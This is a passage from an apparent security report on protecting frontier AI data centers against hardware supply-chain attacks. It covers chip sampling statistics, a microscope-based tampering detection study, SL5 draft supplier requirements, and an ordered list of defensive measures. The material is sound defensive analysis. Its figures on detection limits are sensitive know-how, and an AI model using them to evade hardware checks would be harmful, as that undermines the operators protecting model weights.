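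Nevo's proposed supply chain map would also list alternatives to single-source parts, with their performance and cost. He also suggests reserves of critical components, modelled on the country's emergency oil stocks. A reserve doesn't raise the number of actors needed to cause a stoppage, but it shortens the stoppage if it includes chips from batches that the attacker didn't reach. He expects full-scale SL5 data centers to cost tens of billions of dollars, so a second version of a chip may be affordable by comparison, but spending more wouldn't produce it quickly.

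The smaller devices (the rate limiter, the encryptors, the key-storage chips and the checking machines) can already come from a foundry other than TSMC. Using a second foundry for any of them raises the number of actors needed for theft or corruption.

### Inspect a sample of the chips

The arithmetic for recomputation also applies to testing chips. If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The table assumes a cluster of 100,000 accelerators and a test that detects every altered one.

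| Altered accelerators | What that many could do | Units to test for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | disrupt nearly every rack, if scattered | 29 |
| 1,000 | probably hold every fragment of the model, even if scattered | 299 |
| 144 | hold one full training copy, in two racks | about 2,060 |
| 15 | hold one compact copy of the weights | about 18,000 |

Sampling can catch widespread tampering with few tests, but it needs many to catch a few altered racks. An operator worried about a few altered racks should concentrate on the boundary. The test's quality matters as much as the sample. If the test detects only half of the altered units, finding tampering that affects 1% of units takes a sample of 598. If it can't detect the change, even testing every chip will find nothing.

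One way to look for changes to a chip is to compare it with its design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test by Endres Puschner and colleagues, who had the design files and finished chips for four manufacturing generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so they made small changes to the design files and then searched for the differences without knowing where they were. They took thousands of electron microscope images of each chip's lowest layers, and software compared each standard cell, a small block of circuitry, with the design.

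The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, about one in 3,000. On a processor with a billion cells, the same rate would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. The method works on older chips, but current accelerators use processes several generations newer than 28 nanometres, so it is unclear whether it would work on a Rubin GPU. The researchers expected cleaner rooms, specialised microscopes and machine learning to improve the detection rate.

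Preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it. At an assumed $50,000 each, 299 accelerators would cost about $15 million, or 0.3% of what the cluster's accelerators cost. The larger obstacle is access to the design files, which the comparison needs and Nvidia doesn't give to its customers, so Nvidia would have to run the inspection or let a trusted laboratory do it.

This kind of inspection checks the foundry's work against the designer's plan. If it worked reliably, TSMC would need Nvidia's help to corrupt a run by changing the circuits. Nvidia could still do it alone, because a change in the design would appear in both the chip and the plan. The benefit is larger in a mixed fleet. If Nvidia, Google and Amazon each inspected their own chips, corrupting the models in all three clusters through altered circuits would take three designers instead of one foundry. Comparing layouts wouldn't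 reveal chips that wear out early because of a badly run manufacturing process, so protecting against stoppages also requires long stress tests.

### What the SL5 draft asks of suppliers

The draft requires two suppliers for only one kind of component, the encryptors on links between sites. Thiergart and colleagues excuse operators from diversifying suppliers of other components when there are too few on the market, so an operator could meet the draft's requirements with a single accelerator designer and a single foundry.

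The exception calls for compensating measures without specifying them, but other sections suggest some. Under the draft, operators should test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft doesn't give a sample size. These tests show that the security features work as described, but not that nobody has added anything to the chip. The draft also calls for screening the outside staff who develop critical components, and for physically inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. The inspections would include X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests.

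The draft recommends buying from lists of qualified makers to keep out counterfeits. It describes the US government's Trusted Foundry programme as useful for some components, although private companies can use it only as government contractors. Some operators might go further and have critical components custom-built. That replaces an outside designer with the operator's own staff, but the operator still has to trust whoever fabricates the chip.

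Security features must be designed into a chip before production, so an operator that wants one from its accelerator vendor must ask years ahead. According to NIST's discussion of diversity, which the draft reproduces, a more varied system is also harder to manage and may lead to mistakes.

### An order of work for an operator that keeps its supplier

The table compares the measures. The counts are the fewest firms that could achieve the goal named in the second column.

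| Measure | Goal it helps against | Count before and after | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key split among chips from three foundries | theft of stored copies | 1 to 3 | a few extra chips | working prototype since 2017 |
| Bandwidth cap, with a limiter from outside TSMC | theft over the network | 1 to 2 | restricts training across sites | simple hardware, no agreed limit |
| Two encryptors with chips from different foundries | interception between sites | 1 to 2 | either one can cut the link | on sale |
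| Sampled recomputation on Intel CPUs | corruption | 1 to 2 | slower training or a slow checker | shown only on small models |
| Second foundry for one of three clusters | stoppage of the fleet | 1 to 2 | a second chip design | years away |
| Imaging by each designer | corruption of every model in a mixed fleet | 1 to 3 | destroyed chips, access to designs | shown at 28 nanometres and older |

An operator that can't change its accelerator supplier should start with what it controls itself:

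1. **Close the exits.** Put the weights in one enclave, cap its outgoing data, and buy the limiter from a firm whose chips TSMC doesn't make. Theft comes first because nobody can undo it, and this step needs nothing from Nvidia.
2. **Check the encryptors and keys.** Ask both encryptor suppliers who fabricated their security chips, and replace one device if the answers match. Then divide the checkpoint keys among chips from different foundries.
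3. **Start saving evidence.** Record hashes and keep some training states from unpredictable moments, even before a cross-vendor checker exists. The operator can rerun old steps later, but it can't recover states that it never saved.
4. **Recompute in stages.** Rerun samples on spare accelerators first, to find faulty units. Move on to another vendor's hardware as exact methods improve, and begin with the runs whose corruption would do the most harm.
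5. **Test the hardware that arrives.** Choose units at random from every production lot, and use the next contract to ask Nvidia whether it compares finished chips with its designs and what it finds.
6. **Prepare for a stoppage.** Hold spares from several production lots, and keep an encrypted checkpoint at a site where the developer can rent different accelerators. Neither step raises the count, since with one accelerator designer it stays at one, but both shorten the time that the attack would cost.
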